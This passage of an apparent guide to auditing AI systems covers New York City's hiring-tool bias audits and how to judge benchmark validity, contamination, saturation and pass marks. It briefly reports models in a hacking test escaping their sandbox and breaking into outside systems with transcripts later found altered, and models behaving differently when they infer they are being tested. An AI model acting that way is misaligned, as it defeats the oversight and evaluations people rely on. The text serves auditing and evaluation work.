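The other six criteria cover governance and risk assessment. Somebody at the company must be accountable for bias and have enough influence to change the product, and the company must have assessed the tool's risks within the past year. The law requires neither, but Lam and colleagues include them because they doubt that a company can analyse bias well without knowing where it might arise. In one of their examples, a risk assessment shows that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results. An auditor who learns this can ask whether the impact ratio should measure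 who reaches the first page.

A company can pass this audit even if its tool treats groups differently, because the criteria test whether the company analysed the tool properly and manages the risk. Some criteria also use terms such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently rigorous", which two auditors could easily interpret differently. The criteria go beyond Local Law 144, so a company that fails one may still be complying with the law. The audit report should therefore state which criteria come from the law and which the auditor added.

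All six researchers disclose that they worked for a company that had sold audits based on this framework since 2022. They also warn that little prevents auditors from making their audits easy to pass, so companies can shop around for a lenient auditor.

### What employers published

Two groups of researchers have studied how the law worked in practice. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for audits as a job seeker might. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask about anything the search had missed.

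| Employers | Number | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The low numbers don't prove that employers were breaking the law. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Employers judge for themselves whether they are covered, and outsiders can't check. Of the 26 that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because a missing audit could mean a violation, an exempt tool or no tool at all. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell University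 graduates, so other parts of the job market may look different.

The study shows that a carefully defined metric can fail when the things it applies to are loosely defined. The city defined the impact ratio in detail but let each employer decide whether it had anything to measure.

The published audits contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. The tools may have treated groups that evenly, but employers with bad results also had reason not to publish them. The researchers calculated that ignoring the law would cost at most $547,500 a year in fines, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more.

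Gerchick and colleagues, a team of six, two of them from the American Civil Liberties Union, collected every audit they could find between July 2023 and early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This need not contradict the earlier result, because the two studies count different things. The reports in the earlier study contained about 30 ratios each, and a single low ratio puts an audit in the 53%. The later collection was also larger.

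Missing data is a bigger problem than one would think from either figure. In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the sex or race of some applicants, and in several, of most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much each ratio could change if all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. The city's résumé example, for instance, leaves out 250 people of unknown sex or race. If all of them were women and none had moved forward, the women's selection rate would be 555 out of 1,431, and their ratio would fall from 0.98 to 0.81. If they had all moved forward, it would rise to 1.17. For the 17 Native American women, the same calculation gives a range from 0.05 to 1.84, so the published 0.79 is almost meaningless.

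On this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios in the real audits could have been below 0.8. When the researchers instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. The second assumption is more realistic, but people who decline to state their race may differ from those who do, so neither figure is an estimate of how many tools are biased.

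The audits had other defects. Some used "test data", which the rules allow when an employer has too few real applicants, and sometimes the auditor had filled in random scores, so the resulting impact ratios didn't measure anything about the tool. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition because the formula divides by the highest rate. Auditors had disagreed about which groups' rates could count as the highest. In 62% of the audits, the researchers couldn't tell which job the tool was for, so a reader couldn't undo the effects of pooling.

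One auditor declared that tools "passed" even when it lacked data on the sex or race of the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor failed a tool on anything.

### The Comptroller's review

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, published a review of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The reviewers interviewed officials, read the department's procedures and made test calls to the city's complaints line, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Both write for DCI Consulting Group, which carries out bias audits under the law.

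DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of test calls never reached the department that enforces the law. The department relies mainly on complaints to find violations, and the Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective".

The department had examined 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted their results.

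Much of the gap probably reflects how thoroughly each side checked, rather than rules too vague for two people to apply consistently, because the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. None of the 17 potential violations has yet been proved. The reviewers drew their 32 companies from lists of employers that had published audits, so the results don't cover employers that published none.

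The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and agreed to consult technical experts and review bias audits more closely. It declined to investigate why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations without them. The department is therefore still unlikely to notice an employer that posts nothing unless someone complains.

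### The law at the end of 2026

Local Law 144 remains in force. Cunningham and Witt (2026), two lawyers who surveyed state and local rules in August, describe it alongside newer laws such as an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, which has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026. An auditor working from a general prohibition like this would have to start at the first step and name the harm. New York's rules, by contrast, supply the formula but don't prohibit any result.

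New York City defines the categories for its bias audits as those that federal rules require employers to report on the EEO-1 form. The EEOC (2026) proposed in July to abolish the form, and *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (Hsu, 2026) reports that the commissioners voted 2–1 in December to end the data collection. Once the requirement has gone, it may be unclear which groups a bias audit has to cover.

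The city could fix this by listing the categories in its own rules. Until it does, an auditor can keep using the categories from the last edition of the form and name that edition in the report. The same precaution makes sense for any criterion whose definition comes from another document, because whoever controls that document can change or withdraw it.

### Is a narrow metric worth having?

The case for prescribing one narrow metric is that it makes results comparable. If each company could choose its own definition of fairness, it would probably choose the one on which its tool did best. With a common formula, anyone who has the counts can check the arithmetic, and researchers can combine audits from different firms, as Gerchick and colleagues did. Software can also do much of the work. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe a program that their company, Eticas, built to help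 employers comply, in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*.

The results are much less comparable than one would expect from a shared formula. One audit may measure interviews at a single employer, while another may pool scores from a dozen employers and several jobs. Both report an "impact ratio", but ranking the two tools by that number would be a mistake. The city standardised how the ratio is calculated but left auditors too many choices about the data used. Stricter rules on the data could fix this while keeping the formula.

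Critics also object that the law covers sex and race but not age, disability or pregnancy. Wright and colleagues mention a case that the EEOC settled in 2023, in which a hiring system automatically rejected older applicants. Such a system could still have perfect impact ratios for sex and race.

Age would be fairly easy to add. US law protects workers aged 40 and over, so an auditor could compare applicants in that group with younger ones, if the employer knows their ages. Disability is harder because it covers many different conditions, few applicants disclose theirs to an employer, and a tool that works well for wheelchair users may be useless for blind people. A single ratio for "disabled applicants" would hide most of these differences. An auditor would do better to have people with different disabilities try the tool and to record where they get stuck.

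The most serious omission is whether the tool predicts who will do the job well. A program that picked applicants by lottery would have impact ratios close to 1 in a large enough pool, but it would be worthless to the employer and to good candidates. A tool with a ratio of 0.7 might measure a skill the job requires. Under the federal guidelines, a low ratio started an inquiry, and the employer could respond with evidence that the selection method was related to the job. New York adopted the ratio without requiring that evidence, even for a "culture fit" score, which is the city's own example.

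Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly every audit covered only the required categories, even though the city's rules list what an audit must include "at a minimum" and auditors are free to do more. Companies pay for these audits and have little reason to buy extra tests that might embarrass them, so whoever sets a minimum should expect most audits to stop there.

On balance, a narrow metric is worth prescribing if the rules also fix the data behind it and stop anyone from presenting the result as proof that a tool is unbiased. Local Law 144 does neither well. Its impact ratio can still be useful to an auditor who makes the missing decisions. For the bank's hiring software, they might look like this:

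| Step | Decision |
|---|---|
| Harm | An applicant loses an interview because of sex, race or age |
| Quality | Groups that apply for the same job get interviews at similar rates |
| Metric | The impact ratio for each job, at the cut-off score the bank really uses |
| Groups and data | Sex, race, their combinations, and applicants under 40 or older; all applicants over one year; a range for each ratio that allows for people of unknown sex, race or age |
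| Pass mark | None; the bank publishes its reasons for any ratio below 0.8 |
| Left out | Disability; what interviewers decide later; whether high scorers do the job well |

The bank could examine the last of these omissions separately by comparing applicants' scores with the ratings their managers give them a year later. But it would have ratings only for the people it hired, so it would learn little about how well the rejected applicants would have done.

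## Judging whether an AI benchmark measures what the audit needs

The bank can audit its fee assistant by sampling real conversations, and New York's employers can calculate impact ratios from records of real applicants. Some audits have no such records. A supplier may want assurance on a model nobody uses yet, or a regulator may want to know how an assistant would handle a question customers rarely ask. The auditor then needs test tasks, and the easiest to obtain are often those in an existing AI benchmark.

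### Linking a score to the criterion

A score on an AI benchmark can support an audit conclusion if the tasks represent real use, the scoring is right, and the score tracks the quality the company claims. The engineers' 500 fee questions, on which the assistant scored 97%, may not meet the first condition. Suppose 450 of the questions are simple and 50 are complicated, and the assistant answers 446 of the simple ones and 39 of the complicated ones correctly. If 40% of customers' questions are complicated, it would answer about 91% of customers' questions correctly. An auditor can check for this problem by sorting a random sample of real questions into the same two types. Reweighting the results would help, but the 50 complicated questions would determine 40% of the new score, so the bank should also write more of them.

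Scoring can go wrong even if the questions are good. A program that only looks for "£12" would pass "You won't pay the £12 fee" when the customer does have to pay it, and would fail the correct answer "twelve pounds". The auditor can have two people mark 100 answers by hand, including some that the program passed and some that it failed, and compare the verdicts.

A metric may also reward a system that makes no judgement at all. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from R-Judge, an AI benchmark in which a model reads records of what AI agents did and says whether each record is unsafe. Its main metric, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records the model finds). About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall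 of 1:

F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 ÷ (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

A program that gives every record the same verdict scores higher than five of the 21 real models that Wang and colleagues tested, although all five could tell some safe records from unsafe ones. The program's balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct verdicts on safe records and on unsafe records, is only 0.5. Auditors should always calculate what a system would score by giving the same answer every time.

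### Construct validity

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers can't directly observe a trait such as extraversion and have to argue that answers to a questionnaire reflect it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI. People who rely on a model to file their taxes care about whether it can do the mathematics, not its score on a set of mathematics problems.

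Suppose the supplier of the model behind the fee assistant advertises a score of 92% on a general finance quiz with multiple-choice questions on compound interest, bond prices and accounting. The quiz contains none of the bank's fees and tests the model alone rather than the whole assistant, so the score is weak evidence that the assistant answers fee questions correctly.

A good check is to imagine a change that would worsen the quality and ask whether the score would fall. If the bank raises its overdraft fee and forgets to update the schedule that the assistant reads, customers will get wrong answers, but the quiz score will stay at 92%. A model with a mediocre score might also answer fee questions very well, because copying an amount from a schedule requires little knowledge of finance.

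*Gold vs. Translation* (2026) cites 2025 research in which high scores on medical exam questions did not predict how well models performed on real clinical records. An exam question usually gives the relevant facts in a tidy paragraph, while in a patient's record they may be hidden among years of notes.

The finance quiz could still be valid evidence for another claim, such as that the model knows basic finance. As Wang and colleagues point out, a score is valid or invalid for a particular use, so an auditor can't call an AI benchmark "valid" in general.

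### What reviews of AI benchmarks have found

The largest review of construct validity in tests of language models is *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025). The reviewers began with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts then read the remaining papers and kept the 445 that introduced a new AI benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

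About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the AI benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12%, all the test items came from easily available data, and another 27% used such data for some items. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 53% gave any evidence that their test measured what it was meant to measure.

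These counts are approximate. Most papers had one main reviewer, and when two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their average kappa was 0.52. The review also left out AI benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a conference. But even if several of the percentages are off by ten points, an auditor can't assume that a published test has been validated.

Bean and colleagues turn their findings into an eight-part checklist: define the quality, measure nothing else, choose representative tasks, state the limits of reused data, prepare for leaks, use statistics, analyse errors, and justify the test's validity. They apply it to GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, and judge the set generally valid for that subject. They have more reservations about using it as evidence of "logical reasoning", because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

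In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) scored 24 AI benchmarks against 46 good practices drawn from published research and interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, researchers and users. At least two of the researchers scored each benchmark, giving 0, 5, 10 or 15 points per practice. The average was 10.8 for design but 6.2 for implementation, which includes whether outsiders can run the test. For 14 of the benchmarks, the developers had neither run the same model several times nor reported the statistical uncertainty of their results, and for 17 they provided no easy way to replicate the original results.

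MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, came last with 5.5 points, while GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, scored 11.0. AI companies reported results on both side by side without mentioning the difference in quality. These scores are from 2024, and developers may have fixed some of the problems since, but an auditor can ask the same questions about any benchmark.

Reuel and colleagues warn that they did not assess construct validity and that their scores can't show whether a test suits a particular use. The finance quiz could follow all 46 practices and still not cover the bank's fees.

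Both reviews relied on reading documents. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adds direct evidence from running 56 benchmarks on 53 models. If two benchmarks measure the same quality, they should rank the models in much the same order, and benchmarks of different qualities should agree less. The researchers compared the rankings on 48 of the benchmarks, after excluding four because their scores were too close together and four because of formatting problems.

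Tests of safety qualities such as bias often disagreed, and some pairs ranked the models in nearly opposite orders. Tests of knowledge and reasoning agreed so closely that they may not measure separate abilities. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety tests are badly made, since a word like "bias" can cover several qualities that needn't occur together. For an auditor, the disagreement still means that "scored well on a bias benchmark" is incomplete unless it names the test and describes its questions.

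### Tasks that miss the quality

Desai and colleagues looked more closely at one test, BBQ, which is supposed to measure social bias. In a typical question, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may choose John, but so may an unbiased model that reasons poorly. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

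An auditor can look for this kind of problem by reading 50 randomly chosen items and asking what, besides the quality being audited, could make a system pass or fail each one. The auditor should also check why the system's wrong answers were wrong. If most failures have nothing to do with that quality, the score doesn't measure it. *BenchBrowser* (2026) describes a tool that can help by finding the test items relevant to a user's own purpose, which may be a handful among thousands.

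Convenient sources can also distort a test subtly. Bean and colleagues mention exams taken without a calculator, for which examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on such an exam is weak evidence of how well it handles larger numbers. The bank's engineers might similarly write overdraft questions that all cover exactly one month, because those are the easiest to check.

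If another skill affects the score, the auditor can test that skill separately. For example, the bank could paste the right line of the fee schedule into each question that the assistant got wrong. If the assistant now answers correctly, the error came from how it looks things up. If the benchmark leaves out whole types of task, the auditor should add them or limit the conclusion to what the test covers.

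### Test items in the training data

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet. If that text includes a test's questions and answers, a model can score well by recalling them. Researchers call this contamination.

Leaked items are only one form of contamination. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes five ways information about the answers can reach a model. The table applies them to the bank.

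| Route | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: the test items are in the training data | An engineer posts the 500 questions and answers online | Keep the items private |
| Derivative: the source of the items is in the training data | The model has memorised the bank's public fee page and answers without looking anything up | Use questions that need several sources; control which sources writers use |
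| Temporal: the outcome is in the training data | The test asks for a forecast of complaints after a fee rise, but the model has read the final figures | Ask about outcomes that nobody knew when training ended |
| Distributional: the pattern is in the training data | Every question has the form "What is the fee for…?" | Change the names, amounts and structure of the questions |
| Acquired: the model finds the answers during the test | The assistant opens the answer key in a shared folder | Isolate the test and read the logs |

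Keeping the test items private prevents only direct contamination. But access to information counts as contamination only if it lets the system reach the score without the claimed ability. For example, an assistant that is supposed to read a fee schedule can read it during a test, but not the answer key.

Angulo and colleagues also asked two outside coders to apply their scheme to published documents. The coders often disagreed (median kappa 0.21), mostly about when a category applied. The five routes are therefore a useful checklist, but not yet a reliable grading scheme.

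#### Evidence from 2026

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides unusually direct evidence of leaked items. The researchers tested four base models, which continue a piece of text and have not yet been trained as assistants, on 20 AI benchmarks. They gave each model some solved examples and a question, then let it keep writing after its answer. If the model then wrote out other questions from the same test, the researchers compared them with the originals. They counted an item as leaked only if the full question, any options or context, and the reference answer all matched.

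One model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, reproduced 96% of the items in HumanEval, a coding test, and 85% of those in OpenBookQA, a science quiz. In one case it copied a spelling mistake. When the researchers marked all leaked items as wrong, its average score fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last of the four models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points, so a high score doesn't have to depend on leaked items.

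The lower figures are not estimates of true ability. ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100 to 3.7, but the model could probably have solved many of those problems without having seen them. The method can also miss leaks, because a model may have learned an answer even if it does not recite the question.

An auditor usually has access only to a finished assistant, which makes this test harder to run. The auditor can instead hide part of a test item and ask the model to fill it in. A model that supplies a missing option it could not have worked out has probably seen the item before. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports trying this on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three guessed the hidden parts of newly generated questions much less often than those of older tests.

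Auditors can also change familiar tasks slightly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compared results on 89 coding tasks with results on modified versions. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The modified tasks may have been harder, which could explain some of the drop, so an auditor should have people judge the difficulty of both versions.

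A model's output sometimes suggests that it knows a benchmark's hidden scoring rules. When researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for harmonising a melody in the style of Bach, its list included four vocal ranges that the hidden scoring program checked but the instructions never mentioned. This case proves little alone, since a musician might guess the usual ranges. But the model stated apparent hidden rules while solving nine of 63 tasks, compared with one for its predecessor.

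The best remedy is to write fresh questions of the same kind and rely on the score for those. Whenever a fee changes, the bank gets some fresh questions without extra work, because an assistant that depends on memory will keep quoting the old fee.

An auditor can usually tell from the logs whether a system found the answers during a test, but not always. Angulo and colleagues report that in July 2026, models taking a test of hacking ability escaped their sealed environment and broke into outside systems. Accounts differ on whether the break-in reached an answer key, and investigators found that the transcripts had been altered. For a system that capable, the auditor needs records that the system can't reach.

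### Scores bunched at the top

An AI benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that their scores no longer distinguish them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 AI benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* and found high or very high saturation in 29. They measured each benchmark's saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the statistical uncertainty in that gap, with a smaller result meaning greater saturation.

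The count of 29 depends heavily on how they calculated uncertainty. To stop very large tests from dominating, they treated a test of 10,000 questions as if it had 100. If the best model scored 90% on such a test and the fifth-best 87%, the test would be moderately saturated under their method but hardly saturated if they used all 10,000 questions. The order from most to least saturated is more trustworthy than the count, because it changed little when they tried the full numbers, while only 18% of the tests stayed in the same category.

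An auditor can detect saturation by checking published scores for several recent models. The right response depends on the claim. If the bank says its assistant is more accurate than a competitor's and both score 99%, the test can't support the claim, and the auditor needs harder questions or more of them. If the bank says only that its assistant is accurate, high scores for all the models may be good news. Akhtar and colleagues make the same distinction between a test that is no longer useful and a task that models have mastered.

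Scores can also stop rising because the test is faulty. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, had scoring programs that rejected correct solutions. If every model is stuck at the same score, an auditor should read the items they all get wrong. Software can speed this up. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a tool that its developers used to check 168 AI benchmarks for faulty tasks. The tool only handles tasks with a definite right answer.

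### Sensitivity to wording and scoring

Kearns cites several studies in which trivial changes, such as paraphrasing a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, drastically shifted models' scores. Suppose the bank asks the same 100 fee questions in three ways. The assistant gets 97 right when they use the schedule's own terms, 95 in plain English, and 84 when they are written like hurried text messages. Reporting only the first result would overstate the assistant's accuracy, and reporting only the average of 92 would hide how much worse it does on hurried messages.

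The auditor should choose the main wording before seeing any results, then test several other wordings as well and publish the range of results. Real customers' messages are the best guide to which wording matters most.

The format of a test also matters. When Desai and colleagues compared their results with those of HELM, an earlier project, the model rankings agreed fairly well on ten tests (an average correlation of 0.74) but poorly on four others (0.25). Those four required a model to write an answer that exactly matched a label, and HELM had first given the models examples with answers. Only three models appeared in both projects, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that some tests partly measure whether a model can guess the expected format.

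The choice of scorer can have a similar effect. Desai and colleagues found that two tests with the same scoring format tended to rank models alike, and that this effect was about twice as strong as that of measuring the same quality. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) describes an experiment that separated the effects of the prompts and the scorer, using five tests of harmful behaviour on 13 open models. The safest and least safe models kept their ranks, but fine-tuned models, which have been trained further for a particular purpose, moved up or down depending on the set-up.

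An auditor can copy this design on a small scale. They can score the same answers with a second scorer to see how much the result depends on the scorer, and change the prompts while keeping the same scorer to see how much it depends on the prompts. If either change could reverse the conclusion, the auditor needs human markers or a more precise scoring rule.

### Weak effort to draw out ability

A low score may mean only that the testers didn't try very hard to draw out what the model can do. AI researchers call this "elicitation", and it can include giving the model tools, better instructions, more time or several attempts. For example, a model that succeeds at a task in 10% of independent attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

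The number of attempts matters most when a company claims that its model can't do something dangerous. A criminal can try 20 times, so a test with one attempt gives false reassurance. But customers usually ask the fee assistant once, in their own words, so giving it 20 attempts and keeping the best answer would exaggerate how well it serves them.

The auditor should look for the number of attempts, the tools, the instructions and the computing budget behind each score. Published reports seldom include this information. Angulo and colleagues found that only 13% of the documents they studied reported elicitation budgets. If the information is missing and the claim is that a model can't do something, the auditor should repeat the test with more effort and see whether the score keeps rising.

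Recent models also often infer that they are probably in a test, and some may behave differently when they do. A test score is then weaker evidence of how the system behaves with users, which is another reason to prefer records of real use where they exist.

### "Safety" scores that track general ability

A company can appear to make its models safer simply by making them more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to check for this. They combined each model's results on 12 ability tests into one score, using a statistical method that finds the main direction in which models differ. Then they ranked the models by this score and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the rankings matched.

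MT-Bench, a conversation test that some researchers used to measure alignment with human preferences, had a 79% correlation with ability among the chat models in the study. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. The models are now old, but Desai and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour often agreed more with ability tests than with each other. Tests of refusal and over-refusal were an exception. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, as one would expect if these tests measure caution.

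A safety test can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. More capable models may really make fewer dangerous mistakes, and a customer who gets the right overdraft fee doesn't care whether a safeguard or a better model produced it. The correlation matters when a company claims that a particular safety measure works. Suppose the bank installs a filter against harmful financial advice and switches to a stronger model in the same week, and its safety score rises from 80% to 90%. The auditor should test the new model with and without the filter before the bank credits the filter with any of the improvement.

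An agent can also appear safe because it lacks ability. AgentHarm, one of the tests that Wang and colleagues studied, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. The score doesn't distinguish an agent that refuses from one that tries and fails, so an auditor should ask for the refusal rate separately and check that the agent can complete similar harmless tasks.

Correlations between scores are unreliable when they are calculated from too few models. Wang and colleagues saw a strong trade-off between two safety scores with seven models, a correlation of −0.64, but when they used 18 models the correlation was +0.02. An auditor with results for only a few models would learn more from reading the benchmark's items than from calculating correlations.

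Even a test that is independent of ability may not measure how severe the failures are. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 safety tests and found that 79% scored safety only as a pass or fail rate, regardless of severity. With this scoring, a model that swears at one user in 100 would get the same score as one that helps one user in 100 build a weapon. The auditor can grade the severity of each failure and report the worst ones individually.

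### Openness and secret test items

Intended users must be able to see the criteria, but a developer may train a model on published benchmark questions and answers, on purpose or by accident. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of frontier developers to protect their criteria against gaming, which seems to conflict with showing the criteria to users.

The usual answer is to publish the criterion and the method but withhold the items. The bank would publish its definition of a correct answer, the number and types of questions, how it chose them, how markers scored the answers, and a few examples. Knowing that an answer must match the day's fee schedule doesn't help anyone cheat, because a system satisfies that rule by giving the right fee.

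When the items are secret, outsiders can't check whether the questions are too easy, whether the answer key contains mistakes, or whether the bank removed questions that the assistant got wrong, so they have to trust the auditor. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that researchers need results for individual items to judge a test's validity.

A private test also becomes less secret with use, because a supplier receives the questions each time someone runs the test through its service. The auditor should therefore have a contract that forbids the supplier from training on them. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) used questions about company reports, and although the creator of the questions had kept them offline until publication, it still compared models with different training dates to look for leaks. Akhtar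 and colleagues found no clear sign that private tests saturate more slowly, though only four of the 60 tests they studied were private.

A few precautions reduce the cost:

- A second auditor or a consumer group can inspect all the items under a confidentiality agreement.
- The bank can keep two equivalent sets, publish one after each audit, and write a replacement.
- Test files can carry a "canary", a unique string of characters that lets developers filter the files out of training data. It works only if developers look for it.

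The problem is smaller for the fee assistant than for most systems. Customers send thousands of new questions every month, so the auditor can publish last quarter's questions, with personal details removed, and draw the next sample from conversations that take place after publication.

### Accepting, supplementing or rejecting an AI benchmark

The auditor should answer these questions for the exact system and claim under audit, and record the reasons. If the auditor marks a test "reject" on real use, scoring or quality, its score can't support the conclusion, however well the test does on the other questions. The bank should reject the finance quiz because its tasks differ from answering fee questions. The bank can keep its own 500 questions to supplement real conversations if it adds complicated questions and updates the answer key whenever a fee changes.

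| Question | Accept | Supplement | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the tasks represent real use? | A random sample of items matches real tasks in type and difficulty | Some types are missing; add them or narrow the claim | The items test a different activity |
| Is the scoring right? | Human markers agree with it, and a constant answer scores badly | A few items or rules are wrong; fix them and rescore | Nobody can inspect or repair the scoring |
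| Does the score track the quality? | The score falls when the quality gets worse | Another skill affects the score; test it separately | The score mostly reflects something else |
| Could the system have seen the answers? | The score holds on fresh items | Nobody knows; write fresh items and report both scores | The score collapses on fresh items of equal difficulty |
| Can the test still separate good from bad? | Scores differ by more than chance on the point at issue | Scores bunch at the top; add harder items | The claim is a comparison, and the test can't separate the systems |
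| Does the wording or scorer change the result? | The conclusion holds across several versions | Scores vary; publish the range and use real wording | The conclusion depends on a version that nobody can justify |
| Did the testers try hard enough? | Attempts, tools and instructions fit the claim | Details are missing; repeat the test with more effort | The company claims a model can't do something after a token attempt |
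| Does a "safety" score add anything to ability? | The result holds when ability stays the same | Ability explains part of it; test the safeguard on and off | The company credits a safeguard for a gain that comes from a better model |
| Can users see enough? | The criterion, method and examples are public | The items are secret; have an independent party inspect them | Users can't learn what counts as a correct answer |

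## Setting pass marks and sample sizes

The bank's criterion determines whether a single answer is right, but not how many wrong answers the assistant can give and still pass. The 2% limit in earlier examples was a placeholder. Suppose the bank now proposes a real pass mark of "wrong about fees in at most 1% of enquiries". The auditor has to judge whether 1% is a sensible limit and then decide how many answers to check.

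The word "enquiries" also needs a definition. If the assistant declines 400 of 1,000 enquiries and answers 9 of the other 600 wrongly, its error rate is 0.9% of all enquiries but 1.5% of those it answered. The bank already reports unanswered enquiries separately, so the pass mark should apply only to those the assistant answered.

### Starting from the harm of an error

A useful pass mark reflects what intended users would do with the result. A customer who asks about a fee can either trust the answer or look the fee up. Trusting it makes sense as long as:

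error rate × cost of a wrong answer < cost of checking

Suppose checking an answer takes two minutes, which the customer values at 50p. If a wrong answer would cost £12, the customer should trust the assistant if its error rate is below about 4%. If a wrong answer would cost £50, the limit is 1%. A 1% pass mark therefore suits customers who ask about fairly large fees and is stricter than the others need. A real bank would need to estimate these costs from complaints and customer research.

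One pass mark may not be enough if some errors are much worse than others. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) mentions a skin cancer app that claims 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare that a program that never detected it could score about as well. Such an app needs one limit for missed cancers and another for false alarms. The bank could similarly set a stricter limit for errors that cost a customer more than £100.

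### Where the number can come from

| Source | When it is useful | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A legal limit | The law sets a number for this kind of system and error | Few AI laws contain one |
| Human performance | Users would otherwise ask a person | People and machines make different mistakes |
| The previous system | The company is deciding whether to replace it | A poor predecessor sets a low bar |
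| An agreed tolerance | Users or their representatives can take part | The company usually knows more than they do |

A legal limit has the most authority, but auditors will rarely find one. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) points out that the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and the Council of Europe's AI convention do not put a number on acceptable risk. It calls for a public authority to set a maximum failure rate before testing begins, and compares this to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents society will tolerate for the sake of mobility. Even when a law or guideline contains a number, it may not be a pass mark, as with the four-fifths rule.

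To compare the assistant with people, the auditor can give bank staff the same questions and mark their answers the same way. If staff are wrong 3% of the time, an assistant with a 2% error rate would serve customers better on average. But an assistant with an outdated fee schedule may mislead everyone who asks about the fee, while a confused employee misleads only the customers they speak to.

Comparing the assistant with its predecessor takes more data than checking it against a fixed limit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a test needs about 3,679 prompts for each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 1% to 0.5%.

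An agreed tolerance is probably the bank's best choice. The bank could show its regulator and a consumer group the cost calculation and the staff error rate, and ask them to agree to 1% or propose another figure. The IAASB considers it desirable for the intended users or the party commissioning the audit to acknowledge that specially developed criteria suit the users' purposes.

### Choosing before the results are in

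If the bank chooses a pass mark of 2% after learning that the assistant's error rate is 1.5%, the assistant is certain to pass, and the pass mark is no longer independent of the result. The bank may have good reasons for 2%, but readers can't tell whether it would have chosen 1% if the error rate had been 0.8%.

The bank and the auditor should therefore record the pass mark, the sample size and the rules for excluding answers before anyone marks the sample. If they later find a good reason to change the pass mark, they can report this year's result against the original and use the new one next year.

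### What a sample without errors can show

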